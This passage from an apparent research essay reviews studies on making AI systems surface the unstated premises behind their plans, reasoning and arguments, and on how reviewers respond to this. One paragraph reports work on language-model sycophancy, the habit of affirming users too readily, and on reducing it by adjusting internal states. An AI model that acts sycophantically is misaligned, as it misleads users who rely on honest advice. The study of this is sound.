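Programmers face a similar problem when a model writes code from an incomplete request. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) distinguishes two remedies: questions about what the user wants, and stated assumptions that the user can correct. Its system uses the second. Each task in its benchmark of 180 pieces of code involved two to five unstated assumptions, averaging 3.8.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking about assumptions makes people better at reviewing AI work. Its 214 participants reviewed five AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained an error such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed, either from a list or in their own words. A second group considered what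 would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but only its advantage over the what-if group was statistically significant. The comparison with people who did neither exercise matters more, but its results conflict. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the no-exercise group (odds ratio 0.45).

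One possible explanation is that the statistical model counted wrong answers as right ones. Its ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the raw ranking, and it shows people as more accurate on the faulty plans when the raw figures show the opposite. If the labels were switched, identifying assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake; otherwise, it made mistakes more likely. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the conflict, so the experiment can't settle whether identifying assumptions is better than doing nothing.

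In their interviews with twelve other people, one participant realised while identifying assumptions that the plan put one stakeholder's perspective ahead of another's, although the task description hadn't explicitly called for this. That is close to a contested value premise. Another participant said that the assumptions "gave insight into how the AI thinks", which goes too far because GPT-4o had written the options by working out what each step might assume. They were reconstructions, not a record of how the plan came about.

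A program could also state the premises of every step. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed reasoning text for this purpose. Each step gives its goal and premises and contains everything a user needs to check it, and a click shows which earlier steps it depends on. In an experiment, 80 people checked an AI's answers to four maths problems, two of which were wrong. Some saw the new format and others an ordinary chain of thought:

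| | New format | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers correctly judged right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| Success in correcting wrong answers | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but they didn't judge the answers any better. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The last row covers only people who had recognised at least one mistake (13 of the 37 with the new format and 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one). Schröppel suggests that the new format's length may have cancelled out its benefits, since it made the text about three times as long.

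### Assumptions about the user

Prompting can also draw out a model's assumptions about the person asking. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models for the three most likely descriptions of a user. For a user who asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to frustration with exclusivity, 0.3 to a wish for justification and 0.2 to rebellion against norms. When users asked for personal advice or described conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation".

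Cheng and colleagues then looked for these assumptions in the models' internal states. They could reduce sycophancy, the habit of affirming users too readily, by adjusting those states. This is evidence that such assumptions influence answers, as a premise does when an answer relies on it.

But an assumption about the user isn't a premise of the argument. Correcting it may change the assistant's advice, but it doesn't refute its argument. A tool that displayed only "I assume you dislike cars" could let the user correct a misunderstanding and still leave the disputed value judgment hidden.

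### Arguing against the premise

Debaters learn to attack the premise that matters most, whether or not their opponent stated it. Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, tried to get models to do the same on 100 debate topics. In the fullest version, the model considers stated and unstated premises, picks a critical one and argues against it. Ozaki and colleagues tested this version both as a single prompt and as three separate steps. They also tested simpler versions and a plain request for a counter-argument.

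When GPT-4o ranked the results, the single prompt did best, placing near the top for overall strength 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the plain request. Splitting the same work into three steps did slightly worse than the plain request in a separate ranking (73% against 76%). Ozaki and colleagues think separate steps let early mistakes carry into later ones, including premises the model has invented.

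In the main results, the rankings involving human debate experts cover only the multi-step versions and the plain request, and the plain request ranked first in those too. So the evidence that targeting unstated premises helps comes mostly from GPT-4o, whose rankings agreed only weakly with the experts'. The experts didn't agree strongly with one another either.

Choosing which premise to challenge is difficult even in simple cases. Ozaki and colleagues discuss the argument that schools should abolish homework because it takes up free time, and suggest attacking the premise that free time is inherently more productive. But someone could want children to have free time without thinking it productive at all. A counter-argument about productivity might sound strong but fail to address that person's reasons.

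Critical questions can also guide a search for evidence. The system in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as web queries and builds a counter-argument from the results. For the road charge, it might find that journey times in another city fell less than expected, but no search result could show whether nine small gains make up for one large loss.

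### Noticing a premise and judging it well

A reader can notice more problems without getting better at judging arguments. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that flags possible fallacies in online comments. The 18 people who tried it on a forum became more attentive to the comments but also more cynical about them. More cynicism would help readers dismiss bad comments, but it would also make them doubt good ones, especially since the model behind the tool averaged only 84% accuracy at detecting fallacies.

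For questions with correct answers, researchers can measure the two effects separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses logic questions from the US law school admission test to compare how often people agree with an AI when it is right and how often they recover when it is wrong. Value judgments need a different standard, which could be the reader's own view of the premise. Seeing the average-benefit premise should weaken her support for the road charge if she rejects that premise, and leave her support about the same if she accepts it.

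The invented figures below show why total support isn't enough. Of 100 residents, 55 accept the premise and 45 reject it. The table shows how many support the charge:

| | Among the 55 who accept the premise | Among the 45 who reject it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the premise | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| After a notice that helps | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| After a notice that only makes people suspicious | 22 | 18 | 40 |

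Both notices reduce support by 20 people. After the first, opinions about the charge follow opinions about the premise. The seven who still support it may have other reasons, such as cleaner air. The second makes everyone more sceptical, including people who have no objection to the premise. This difference wouldn't be visible in an experiment that reported only the drop in support, or only how many people noticed the premise.

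### How surfacing a premise can mislead

The most obvious drawback is length. The reconstructions by Ryu and colleagues contain about three implicit premises per argument, most of which nobody would dispute. If an answer lists ten assumptions in random order and the reader stops after three, she has a 30% chance of seeing the one that matters. A program should therefore put the most contested and decisive premise first, but the question-writing systems were weakest at making that choice.

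A wrongly attributed premise can do more damage than a long list. If the program reports the sweeping premise, the reader may reject the road charge for the wrong reason. Fischer and colleagues saw a similar error when they had a language model write the questions for clinicians. A few questions mentioned factors, such as haemoglobin levels, that weren't in the patient data. Careful wording can limit the harm. "The argument needs something like this" is a weaker claim than "the assistant believes this", and it leaves room for a narrower premise.

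Stating a missing premise can also make a poor argument more persuasive. In experiments by Voss and Van Dyke, completed arguments got higher ratings. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that misleading AI explanations increased people's belief in false information more than a verdict alone did, but had less effect when they were logically invalid. So a program that repairs the logic of a bad argument might remove the flaw that would have made readers suspicious. It could reduce this risk by marking the premise as disputed and adding who would reject it and why.

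A model that audits its own answer may overlook the same things twice. If it never considered the commuter on two buses, it may not think to ask about her. Favero and colleagues' tests provide slight evidence of this. When Llama 3.1 chose among its own questions, 53.2% of its choices were useful, the same as for all the questions it had written. When models from other companies chose, the figure was about 57%. The gap is small, and GPT-4o had the highest automatic scores of the team's three entries when it both wrote and chose the questions, so using the same model twice isn't always a handicap. Using a second model is also only a partial solution, because different models often make the same mistakes. Objections from drivers, bus passengers and shopkeepers would be a better check.

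Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for software designers, cites Danry and colleagues' result to support showing questions next to AI output. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with the product's users.

A notice that addresses what readers are likely to assume would be worth testing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which an AI explained how its reasoning differed from a person's likely answer. This improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without reducing their accuracy. For the road charge, the notice could read: "You may be assuming that nobody will end up much worse off. That isn't guaranteed. The argument requires only that the average resident gain." This would correct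 readers who had assumed the fairness premise, and most people would finish it because it is short. To write it, the designers would first have to ask readers what they had assumed.
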